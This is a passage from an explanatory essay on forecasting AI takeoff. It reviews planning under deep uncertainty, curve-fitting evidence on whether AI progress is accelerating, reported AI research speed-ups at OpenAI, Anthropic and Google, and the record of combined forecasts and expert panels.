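titotal's own advice was to look for plans that are "robust to extreme uncertainty" and to avoid actions that would turn out terribly if one were wrong. Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, developed a systematic way of doing this, known as planning under deep uncertainty. Uncertainty is deep when the people involved don't know, or can't agree on, which model is right or what the probabilities are.

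Lempert's approach starts with a plan, whereas ordinary planning starts with a forecast and looks for the plan that suits it best. Planners run the plan through many models with many different inputs to find the conditions in which it fails badly. They then change the plan, perhaps by adding warning signs to watch for and steps to take if they appear, and test it again. They want a plan that does tolerably well across almost all the models, even if another plan would do better in some of them.

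A small example shows how far this can replace a forecast. Suppose preparing for a fast takeoff means a loss of 2 whether or not one happens. Being unprepared for one means a loss of 20, which preparation would prevent.

| | Fast takeoff | No fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 2 | 2 |
| Do not prepare | 20 | 0 |

If p is the probability of a fast takeoff, the average loss from going unprepared is 20p. Preparing is better when 20p is more than 2, which means p is above 10%. A planner who knows only a range for p may still have a clear answer.

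| Range for p | What it implies |
|---|---|
| 15–60% | Prepare |
| 1–6% | Do not prepare |
| 3–40% | Unsettled: preparing could waste up to 1.4, not preparing could lose up to 6 |
| 3–12% | Unsettled: preparing could waste up to 1.4, not preparing could lose up to 0.4 |

When the range includes 10%, the planner needs either better evidence or a rule for choosing. One common rule is to minimise the largest possible regret. If no fast takeoff happens, someone who prepared regrets spending 2, and if one does happen, someone who didn't prepare regrets losing 18 more than they had to. The rule therefore favours preparing, but it ignores probability, so it would favour preparing even if p were one in a million.

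The costs are uncertain too. If preparation removed only half of the loss, it would be worthwhile only at probabilities above 20%, so a range of 15–60% would no longer settle whether to prepare.

With takeoff models, the range will often include the threshold, because a single low forecast is enough to extend it downwards. In the earlier example, the three models forecast 5%, 30% and 70%, so the range includes 10%, but any weighted average of the three is above 10% as long as the first model gets less than 80% of the weight. Rough weights would settle a choice that the range alone leaves open, so a planner who refuses to use any weights gives up useful information.

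Planners also have to decide which models to include. The AI Futures Project points out that "extreme uncertainty" could mean spreading the probability of advanced AI's arrival evenly over the next thousand years, or giving some weight to people at AI companies who expect it soon. The first gives a 1% chance that it arrives in the next decade, and the second could easily give more than 10%. In the example, a planner who cared only about a fast takeoff in that decade might make opposite choices under the two readings.

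### When no plan suits every timeline

Michelle Ma, in *The practical value of flawed models*, praised titotal's technical work but disputed the advice. Someone who declines to act on a bad model is still acting on a model, usually an unstated one in which the next few decades resemble the last few. Ma looked for life decisions that people had based on *AI 2027* and found some who had moved into AI safety work, changed how much they saved, or put off having children or buying a house. She considered these reasonable precautions that would do no irreversible damage if AI progress turned out to be slow. (Putting off having children can be harder to reverse than she allows.)

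More importantly, she argues that a robust plan may not exist. In AI policy, what is politically possible within five years is very different from what is possible within 50. Someone who expects advanced AI soon might take a job in a state government now, while someone who expects it in 30 years might spend a decade building expertise. Doing a little of both could turn out badly whether advanced AI arrives early or late. Some invented scores illustrate this (higher is better).

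| Plan | AI arrives soon | AI arrives late |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | 10 | 2 |
| Build expertise | 1 | 10 |
| Do some of each | 4 | 4 |

The mixed plan never has the highest average score, whatever the chance of an early arrival, though a cautious planner might choose it because it has the best worst case. If that chance is above 47%, acting now has the highest average, and below 47%, building expertise does. Even at 47%, where those two tie at about 5.8, the mixed plan averages 4. In a case like this, even a rough forecast is worth having, because it can show which side of 47% is more likely.

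The difficulty is smaller for a large group than for one person. If half of the people working on AI policy act now and the other half build expertise, the average score is 5.5 when AI arrives soon and 6 when it arrives late. Both scores are higher than if everyone did some of each. Funders and governments can therefore divide their support between people pursuing each strategy, an option that someone choosing a single career doesn't have.

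## Can the evidence pick out the right model?

Planners would need to hedge less between early and late arrival if the evidence showed which model of takeoff was right. The most direct test is to fit rival curves to the record of AI progress and see which best predicts results left out of the fit.

### Eight curves and four measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes a test of this kind from April. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each of four measures of capability: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizons, an index built from several mathematics tests, and one built from WeirdML, a set of machine learning tasks in which an AI gets five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools.

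| Curve | What it implies about the pace of progress |
|---|---|
| One straight line | constant |
| Two separate straight lines | one pace for reasoning models, another for the rest |
| A line with at most one bend | constant, or changes once |
| A line plus a logarithmic term | rises, but more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | rises by the same amount every year |
| Power law | rises as a power of time |
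| Exponential | rises by the same percentage every year |
| Hyperbola | becomes infinite at a finite date |

Epoch AI scored the curves only on data from after the period used to fit them. For time horizons, it started with the data up to January 2024, fitted each curve, and measured how far the curve's predictions for the next six months were from the actual results. Then it added one more observation and repeated the process.

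Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, and two separate straight lines did best on them overall. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, jumped ahead when they appeared in 2024 and then improved about two to three times as fast as other models. WeirdML showed no acceleration, although it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

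Epoch AI reran the comparison with one observation removed at a time, and counted a curve among the best if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of the reruns. On each of the three measures, several upward-bending curves did nearly as well as the two lines, so Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate precisely.

Two straight lines don't look much like a feedback loop. They describe a single change, which came when companies began training models to reason, before AI was doing much AI research. But the lines don't include a cause, so they can't be used to predict the next change. Within the same few months, companies also began using more computing power to run their models and more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and the data cannot separate these causes. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers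 and reinforcement learning works best, so progress elsewhere may have been slower.

Six months is a sensible test period when the record covers only a few years, but it's too short to distinguish between curves that diverge later. For example, an index might follow either the quadratic 100 + 8.33t + 2.08t² or the hyperbola 1,000/(10 − t), where t is the time in years.

| Years | Quadratic | Hyperbola |
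|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 125 | 125 |
| 4 | 167 | 167 |
| 4.5 | 180 | 182 |
| 6 | 225 | 250 |
| 8 | 300 | 500 |
| 10 | 392 | infinite |

The curves stay less than one point apart for the first four years. Someone who fitted both to those four years and tested them on the next six months would need to detect a gap of about two points. This is a practical version of Ord's result that measurements over a finite period cannot show whether growth ends in a singularity.

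### How the choice of unit changes the answer

Whether progress is accelerating also depends on the scale used to measure it. Suppose the time horizon starts at one hour and doubles every four months, so that it reaches 8 hours after one year, 64 after two and 512 after three. The yearly gain in hours grows from 7 to 56 to 448, so progress is accelerating on that scale, but it is steady if we count doublings, because there are three every year.

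Epoch AI took the logarithm of the time horizon before fitting its curves. A straight line therefore means exponential growth in hours, and the "exponential" curve means that the doubling time keeps shrinking. A reader who compared the curves by name with a model of time horizons in hours would mistake the straight line for linear growth and the "exponential" curve for ordinary exponential growth.

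The mathematics index has a similar choice built into it. Like the Elo rating in chess, its ability score follows the logarithm of the odds of success. If a fixed gain in ability multiplies those odds by 2.7, two such gains raise an AI's chance of answering a question correctly from 50% to 73% and then to 88%.

A model of takeoff needs to measure research output, because the feedback runs through it. An index can rise steadily while research output grows exponentially or hardly at all. Cunningham and colleagues try to convert index points into research output, using figures of 9% and 15% per point.

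A total can also appear to accelerate when its parts grow steadily at different rates. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, observes that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026, although it looks roughly straight on a logarithmic chart, which suggests steady exponential growth. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total growth sped up as Anthropic's share of the revenue rose.

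If one company earns $10 billion and triples its earnings every year, and another earns $1 billion and grows tenfold every year, their combined earnings grow 3.6-fold in the first year, 4.8-fold in the second and 6.7-fold in the third, even though neither company's growth rate has changed. A curve that becomes infinite within a finite time might fit this total well for several years, but the total's growth rate would level off at tenfold a year.

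### OpenAI's loss record

In autumn 2026 three leading companies released, or let others release, new evidence about their own progress. OpenAI's evidence is about pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. The model's loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss record on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics.

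In METR's analysis two days later, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a line with one bend to the losses of 13 models on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Falling to that range from 0.76 would take roughly five months at the new rate and three years at the old one.

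Under the usual scaling laws, each doubling of effective compute removes a fixed percentage of the loss that better models can still eliminate, so each doubling lowers the loss by less than the one before. If effective compute had grown steadily, the loss should therefore have fallen more and more slowly. Something clearly changed at OpenAI, but the record doesn't show that AI research by AI was the cause.

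Much of the factor of seven comes from how slow the earlier period was. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. The drop in loss from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was about 0.08, roughly the whole decline that the slow part of METR's line implies. So the "old rate" averages one early drop with a long plateau.

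*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, attributes the plateau to OpenAI's failure to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman of OpenAI described the company's model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this view, OpenAI fixed its problems and then used up a backlog of human ideas and computing power within a few months. If the loss had instead fallen evenly from GPT-4 in March 2023 to 0.76 in autumn 2026, the rate would have been about 0.04 a year, twice the old rate and about a quarter of the new one.

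This account is worth taking seriously because it assumes no new cause and matches what OpenAI had said about its own delays. If it is right, the loss should fall more slowly again once the backlog is gone, whereas a feedback loop should keep it falling fast.

Part of the plateau could also be an artefact. Models read text in pieces called tokens, and OpenAI changed how it divides text between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Suppose a passage has 1,000 tokens and a total loss of 910, or 0.91 per token. If the new method divides it into 900 longer tokens, an equally good model has a loss of 1.01 per token. Without a correction, real progress after GPT-4 would look smaller than it was. Mowshowitz reports that Ord worries that the graph's shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits the test sample is small.

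A larger limitation is that loss leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with the reasoning model o3. Their losses were about the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 on capability and o3 scored 149, largely because of reinforcement learning. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that, among models whose weights anyone can download, capability at a fixed loss still rises about half as fast as the capability of the best models.

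The two kinds of measure therefore give different dates for when progress sped up. Epoch AI's indices show the acceleration in 2024, when OpenAI's loss was flat, and the loss record shows it in 2026. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, has since published that company's loss curve too, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and also stresses that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. If a forecaster fitted a model to only one kind of measure, that choice would determine when the model dated the acceleration.

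### Anthropic and Google

METR spent eleven weeks investigating inside Anthropic and estimated that, on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

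The 95% interval accounts only for noise under one method of analysis. It excludes 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, but a different method gives 1.1. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

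The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, offers an explanation other than AI doing research for why Anthropic's models began improving about twice as fast in late 2025. OpenAI's models had a similar speed-up in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. If that speed-up came from reinforcement learning, Anthropic's might be the same change arriving later. Nobody attributed OpenAI's speed-up to AI doing research, because AI agents were not good enough then. And if each speed-up had a new cause that applied to everyone, the industry as a whole should have sped up twice, but it has not.

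Another LessWrong user, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that it also fits a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. METR's analysis is evidence against a jump with no change of pace. But a jump plus a smaller change of pace would leave less acceleration to attribute to AI research.

Google DeepMind came to a different conclusion about itself. Its safety report for *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, but some automated components with humans still involved. The news site Decrypt reported in October that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but that a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company credited Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment. Yet in an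 interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

Google's report and METR's don't contradict each other. They describe different companies, and one company may use AI more effectively than another. AI could also speed up many parts of research without shortening the whole process much, if the slowest part still takes as long.

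### What the models would have predicted

All of this evidence comes from partly automated research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) concludes from early evidence on a test called InnovationEval that AI cannot yet automate AI research. Most takeoff models describe what happens once AI can do so, and few made dated forecasts for 2026, but we can still work out roughly what each would predict.

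| Model | Expectation while AI does part of the research | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Jones-type equation, r above 1 | Progress speeds up, and goes on doing so after full automation | Fits METR's estimate |
| Jones-type equation, r below 1 | Progress speeds up while AI takes over more work, then slows | Fits METR's estimate equally well |
| Fixed compute as a strict bottleneck | Extra AI labour makes almost no difference | Fits Google's report, but not METR's |
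| Trammell's limits on parallel work | Gains shrink as researchers get in each other's way | No clear sign of this yet |
| AI Futures Model with Kokotajlo's numbers | Less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November | Too slow, if METR is right |
| Two straight lines | The steady pace of the reasoning era continues | Fits Google better than Anthropic |

The first two rows matter most for takeoff, and the evidence hardly distinguishes between them. A rising share of AI labour speeds up research whether r is 0.7 or 1.5. The difference appears only when the share stops rising and further gains have to come from the feedback loop.

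The evidence is a better test of the bottleneck in computing power. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's factor of two. Progress comes partly from better software and partly from growth in training compute. If software's share used to be between half and two-thirds, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, software must now improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. If labour and experimental compute are equally important, the speed-up in labour must be roughly the square of that. Allowing for ideas getting harder to find, Cotra suggests an uplift of about 10 for Anthropic's researchers, close to the 12 that staff informally report.

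The following table shows how much an uplift of 10 would multiply research effort under different elasticities of substitution σ, assuming equal weights on labour and compute and no extra compute. The last column is for an uplift of 1,000.

| σ | Uplift of 10 | Uplift of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

A speed-up of 2.5 to 3 would rule out a σ of zero, which one of Whitfill and Wu's estimates pointed to, and would count against a σ of 0.5. It could not distinguish 0.83 from 1, even though these values lead to very different amounts of progress later.

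Even this depends on the uplift being about 10. Cotra's calculation assumes that σ is 1, so its result can't be evidence about σ. The independent figure is self-reported by staff, and people have overestimated AI's help before. METR's *Notes* include an argument by Thomas Kwa that an eightfold rise in merged code at Anthropic implies an uplift of more than 2. If the uplift were only 2 and σ were 1, research effort would rise by a factor of 1.4, and something other than AI labour would have to explain most of the acceleration.

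Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, makes a similar distinction. He now thinks full automation of AI research is much closer, but has moved only moderately towards expecting an explosion after it. Progress has sped up as labour has grown faster, without faster growth in compute, which is evidence against the strictest compute bottleneck. But he had always thought it more plausible that a shortage of compute would start to matter later. He also notes that anyone who doubts AI caused the acceleration needs another explanation, perhaps that research effort yields more progress than they had thought. Since r measures that yield, a higher yield would also make an explosion somewhat more likely.

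Better records could help distinguish between some of the models. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) considers a technique that makes small training runs 1.1 times as efficient but very large ones four times as efficient. A company that measured progress over many years of growth would attribute a fourfold gain to software, although it would have gained only 10% if its stock of chips had stayed small. If companies measure progress every few months, as he guesses they do, their scale barely changes between measurements and the error is small. Companies could settle this by publishing how they measure progress.

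People who follow the evidence closely have reached very different views. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. On 13 November he said he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because of AI's rapid progress in mathematics. In a debate on Patel's podcast two weeks later, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median estimate for full automation was 2040.

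### When every model is wrong

A forecaster might hope that more data will eventually settle the question. The standard method is Bayes' rule, which updates the odds between two models:

odds after the data = odds before × (probability of the data under model 1 ÷ probability of the data under model 2)

If one of the two models is true, each observation moves the odds in its favour on average, and enough data will identify it. But if both are wrong, the odds can become just as extreme, so extreme odds alone don't show that the favoured model is true.

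Suppose a coin is fair, but one model gives heads a 60% chance and the other gives it 40%. The models are equally wrong. Each head multiplies the odds for the 60% model by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. In 100 tosses of a fair coin, 55 heads and 45 tails would be an ordinary result. If the models started at even odds, the ten extra heads would put the odds for the 60% model at 1.5^10, or about 58 to 1. If there were 45 heads instead, the 40% model would be ahead by the same amount.

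In general, the natural logarithm of the odds between two equally wrong models follows a random walk. If each observation moves it up or down with a standard deviation of 1, the moves partly cancel out, and its standard deviation after n observations is √n. After 100 observations that is 10, which corresponds to odds of about 22,000 to 1. The table shows how often one of the two models would have a probability above 99%.

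| Observations | Standard deviation of the log odds | Chance that one model exceeds 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 15% |
| 100 | 10 | 65% |
| 1,000 | 32 | 88% |

When models are equally wrong, Bayesian methods can strongly support one of them in one data set and a rival in the next, and more data makes this false confidence more likely. The biologists Ziheng Yang and Tianqi Zhu showed this in 2018, after noticing that Bayesian methods for reconstructing evolutionary trees often gave near-certainty to trees that were probably wrong.

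In 2020, Oscar Oelrich and colleagues found the same pattern in economics and neuroscience, where the probabilities concentrated on one model even when no model did much better on other measures of fit. They found this is likely when the models approximate reality in very different ways, when each has many adjustable parameters that the others lack, and when the models underestimate how variable the data are.

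Takeoff models could easily meet all three conditions. The last can lead to far too much confidence in one model, even with few observations. If two curves are compared on the assumption that errors are normally distributed and half as large as they really are, every difference between the curves' squared errors counts four times as much as it should, and odds that should be 10 to 1 become 10,000 to 1.

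Counting the same evidence repeatedly has a similar effect. Epoch AI ran some of its comparisons on daily data, filling in the days between releases. This turns a few dozen releases into hundreds of points without adding information. To account for this, Epoch AI removed whole blocks of days when it checked how stable the rankings were. Someone who treated the daily points as independent observations when applying Bayes' rule would probably become almost certain of one curve.

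### Weighting models by how well they predict together

Stacking is a way to choose weights without assuming that any of the models is true. It asks which mixture of the models would have predicted best. For each past observation, every model states a probability for what happened, using only the other observations. The statistician then chooses the weights, none of them negative and all adding up to 1, that make this total as large as possible:

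score = sum over all observations of log(w₁ × P₁ + w₂ × P₂ + …)

Here P₁ is the probability the first model assigned to the result that occurred, and w₁ is that model's weight. When the data are in time order, each model should predict a result using only earlier observations, as in Epoch AI's test.

In the coin example, a mixture that puts weight w on the 60% model gives heads a probability of 0.4 + 0.2w. The mixture scores best when this probability matches the share of heads seen.

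| Tosses | Heads | Bayesian odds for the 60% model | Its stacking weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55 | 58 to 1 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 516 | about 430,000 to 1 | 0.58 |

Both results are about equally typical of a fair coin. As the tosses accumulate, Bayes' rule gives a false model higher and higher probability, while stacking moves towards equal weights, which give heads the correct 50% chance. Duplicate models also don't change stacking's combined forecast. If someone adds a copy of the 60% model, the two copies share the original's weight.

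Stacking can't correct an error that all the models share. If the coin landed heads 70% of the time, no mixture of 40% and 60% could reach that figure, and stacking would eventually put all the weight on the 60% model. A stacking weight also isn't the probability that a model is true, so the weight of 0.75 does not mean there is a 75% chance that the coin lands heads 60% of the time. To answer a question such as whether r is above 1, a forecaster needs the probability that each model is true.

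Stacking also needs models that forecast the same quantity, assign a probability to each possible result, and can be scored against many results. Epoch AI's curves, which predict index scores, come close to meeting these requirements, and statisticians could stack them after adding a margin of error. But removing a single release could change which curve ranked first, so the weights would be rough.

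The takeoff models are much further from meeting these conditions. Neither Tadepalli's returns nor Davidson and Houlden's years of progress are forecasts of a score that companies report every few months. Researchers could rerun such models from 2023 to predict later index scores, but they would already know the results when they chose the inputs. Even if the weights came from forecasts made six months ahead, before the results were known, they would apply to the period after full automation only if the same models stayed accurate then, and the models disagree most about that period.

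## Have combined forecasts done better than single models?

Nobody can test models of takeoff against a real one yet, but forecasters in economics, epidemiology and climate science have combined rival models for decades and compared the results with what happened. A short calculation explains most of the successes and failures of these combined forecasts.

### What averaging can remove

Suppose n models forecast the same quantity. They are equally good and unbiased, meaning that none is too high or too low on average. Let ρ (rho) be the correlation between the errors of any two models, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same error. If someone averages the forecasts,

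variance of the average's error = variance of one model's error × (1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ)

The bracket equals ρ + (1 − ρ)/n. Adding models shrinks only the second term, so the variance of the average never falls below ρ times one model's variance. The table gives the variance of the average as a percentage of one model's.

| Number of models | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 90% |
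| 3 | 33% | 67% | 87% |
| 10 | 10% | 55% | 82% |
| 100 | 1% | 51% | 80% |

The typical size of an error is the square root of the variance, so averaging reduces it by a smaller percentage than it reduces the variance. Averaging three independent models cuts the typical error by 42%, but averaging three models whose errors correlate at 0.8 cuts it by only 7%. At that correlation, averaging a hundred models reduces error about as much as averaging 1.25 independent ones. Someone with three such models would gain little from adding seven more of the same kind, and much more from finding three whose errors correlate at 0.5.

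Nobody has measured ρ for models of takeoff. It is probably high among models that share a Jones-type equation, and among the three methods in the AI Futures Project's August forecast, which had the same authors and the same assumptions about effective compute.

When forecasts are probabilities, an equal mixture of models never has a worse Brier score than the models' average score, whatever the value of ρ. The Brier score is a common way to score a forecast. It is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. For example, if three models put the chance of a fast takeoff at 5%, 30% and 70%, an equal mixture of them gives 35%.

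| | 5% model | 30% model | 70% model | Average of the three scores | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| No fast takeoff | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.19 | 0.12 |

Whichever outcome occurs, the mixture scores 0.07 better than the average of its members, because the gap always equals the variance of their forecasts. But in each row at least one model scores better than the mixture. Mixing therefore helps a forecaster unless they can tell which model is best, in which case they would score better using that model alone.

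### Why equal weights are hard to beat

The modern literature on combining forecasts began in 1969, when John Bates and Clive Granger showed that a combination of two forecasts of airline passenger numbers could be more accurate than either. *Combining forecasts* (Clemen, 1989) reviewed the research that followed and concluded that combining can improve accuracy substantially, and that simple methods often do about as well as complicated ones.

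That second finding surprised statisticians, because a better model ought to get more weight. Bates and Granger had proposed calculating the best weights from the models' past errors and the correlations between those errors. In practice, plain averages kept beating combinations that used weights economists had carefully estimated. James Stock and Mark Watson named this the "forecast combination puzzle" in 2004, as *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) recounts.

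*Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) gives Jeremy Smith and Kenneth Wallis's explanation of why equal weights can do better than estimated ones, which is that estimating the weights adds error. Suppose two unbiased models have independent errors with variances of 1 and 1.5. The best weights, 0.6 and 0.4, give the combination a variance of 0.6, while equal weights give 0.625, about 4% more. If the forecaster's estimate of the first weight typically misses by more than 0.1, the estimated weights do worse than equal ones. Getting within 0.1 would take roughly two dozen past forecasts from each model, all with known results.

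Forecasters of takeoff have no past results, so they have even less reason to trust finely tuned weights. But the argument for equal weights applies only when the models are of similar quality. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a Metaculus contest between AI forecasting programs and a team of ten professional forecasters, scored so that zero means a tie. A team of the ten best programs scored −0.26, nearly a tie, while a team of all 274 programs scored −12.08. Equal weights work badly when most of the models are poor, so a forecaster still has to decide which ones are good enough to include.

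### Epidemics and the climate

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub was one of the largest tests of combined forecasts. Universities, companies and individuals submitted predictions every week, using any data and methods they chose. By May 2022 the hub had collected more than 92 million predictions from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*.

Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, compared 28 models' short-term forecasts of weekly deaths over 79 weeks in 55 places. One of the 28 was the Hub's ensemble, which for most of that time was the median of the submitted forecasts. The ensemble was more accurate than every model that contributed to it. This is a much stronger result than averaging guarantees, which is only that a mixture will do better than its average member. The ensemble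 probably did so well because each model's accuracy varied a lot over time and between places, while the ensemble's was steadier.

In 2024, Velma Lopez and colleagues examined the Hub's forecasts of cases, rather than deaths, and found that ensembles again did better than other approaches. But all the forecasts were least reliable when cases were changing quickly. While the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves were growing, intervals that should have contained 95% of the outcomes contained fewer than half. Most models' forecasts were slow to reflect a new wave, so combining them did not help much. Takeoff would also be a period of rapid change, so these waves are the part of the COVID-19 record that most resembles it.

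Climate scientists face the problem of shared errors more directly, because many climate models use the same code for the oceans or the atmosphere, or descend from the same older model. The average of many models usually matches the observed climate better than nearly any single model does. But Christopher Pennell and Thomas Reichler estimated in 2011 that a set of 24 models contained only about as much information as eight independent models. In the simple formula above, an average correlation of just 0.09 would produce that loss.

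Equal weighting also failed in climate science when some of the models were clearly wrong. In the models used for the 2021 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), doubling the carbon dioxide in the air eventually caused 1.8 to 5.6°C of warming. The IPCC judged from other evidence, such as past climates and observed warming, that the true figure was very likely between 2 and 5°C. It therefore gave less weight to models that disagreed with the observed record. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues warned in 2022 that researchers who kept weighting all the models equally would exaggerate future warming.

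The AI Futures Project tried something similar in November. Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulations in their model that matched METR's evidence that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. In these runs, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. When they also required a 1.2-times speed-up in May, the date moved later. This kind of filtering is sensible but riskier here than in climate science. Very few of the original runs had sped up that much by November, so the new date depends on how the model behaves at its extremes. The filter also relies on a single, disputed estimate, whereas the IPCC had several independent lines of evidence.

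### Experts with many ideas and experts with one

Tetlock's research, which Karnofsky cited in favour of cluster thinking, compared people rather than models. Over about two decades, Tetlock collected more than 80,000 forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics, and he published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He used a questionnaire about how the experts reasoned to place them on a scale between "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea, and "foxes", who draw on many ideas and expect exceptions.

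The foxes were more accurate, and their stated probabilities were closer to how often the events happened. Hedgehogs did particularly badly on long-range forecasts in their own specialities, where they knew enough to explain away evidence against their idea. Someone who has spent years on one model of takeoff could easily explain away evidence against it in the same way.

But the foxes did better only on average, and simple statistical rules that extrapolated past trends did better than either group. The study also compared different people, so it can't show that a hedgehog would improve by using more models. When Tetlock asked experts to imagine several scenarios in detail, foxes were more likely than hedgehogs to raise the probability of each one, until the total was far above 100%. A forecaster who reads several vivid takeoff models in a row could make the same mistake, and requiring the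 models' weights to add up to 1 is a good protection against it.

### How expert panels have done on AI

The largest early test of forecasts about AI was the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose extinction estimates Narayanan and Kapoor discuss. It included 169 experts and superforecasters (people who had done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the 38 questions that have known answers.

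Pooling forecasts by taking the median improved accuracy by about one standard deviation compared with individual participants, but the medians did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The Institute says this is partly because many questions concerned rare events or quantities that change slowly.

On AI, both groups gave low probabilities to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
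|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These four results are not four separate tests, because the same general improvement in language models raised them all. The forecasters also weren't too cautious about technology in general. They greatly overestimated how far the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity would fall and how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air.

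Later panels have mostly made the same mistake about AI. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has regularly surveyed experts, superforecasters and the public since 2025. Its median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). These are seven famous problems in mathematics, each with a million-dollar prize. AI seems to have solved one, about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. A solution in 2026 would be consistent with a 60% chance by 2040, but few people expected one so soon. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, in which the median date for AI to solve a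 problem of this kind was about 2054.

Even forecasts for the same year went out of date quickly. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panel forecast the longest time horizon, at an 80% success rate, that any AI would reach by the end of the year. The medians were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a measurement of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The experts' median would be right only if the time horizon grew by about 10% in the remaining seven and a half months, which is less than it had recently grown in a single month.

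Murphy and colleagues also found that about half the variance in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Someone who consulted only one typical expert would therefore see about half the variance.

The 421 people who answered a public survey around the start of 2025 did considerably better. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, their forecasts showed no general tendency to underestimate progress on technical tests.

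| Measure | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing problems in real software) | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 41% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

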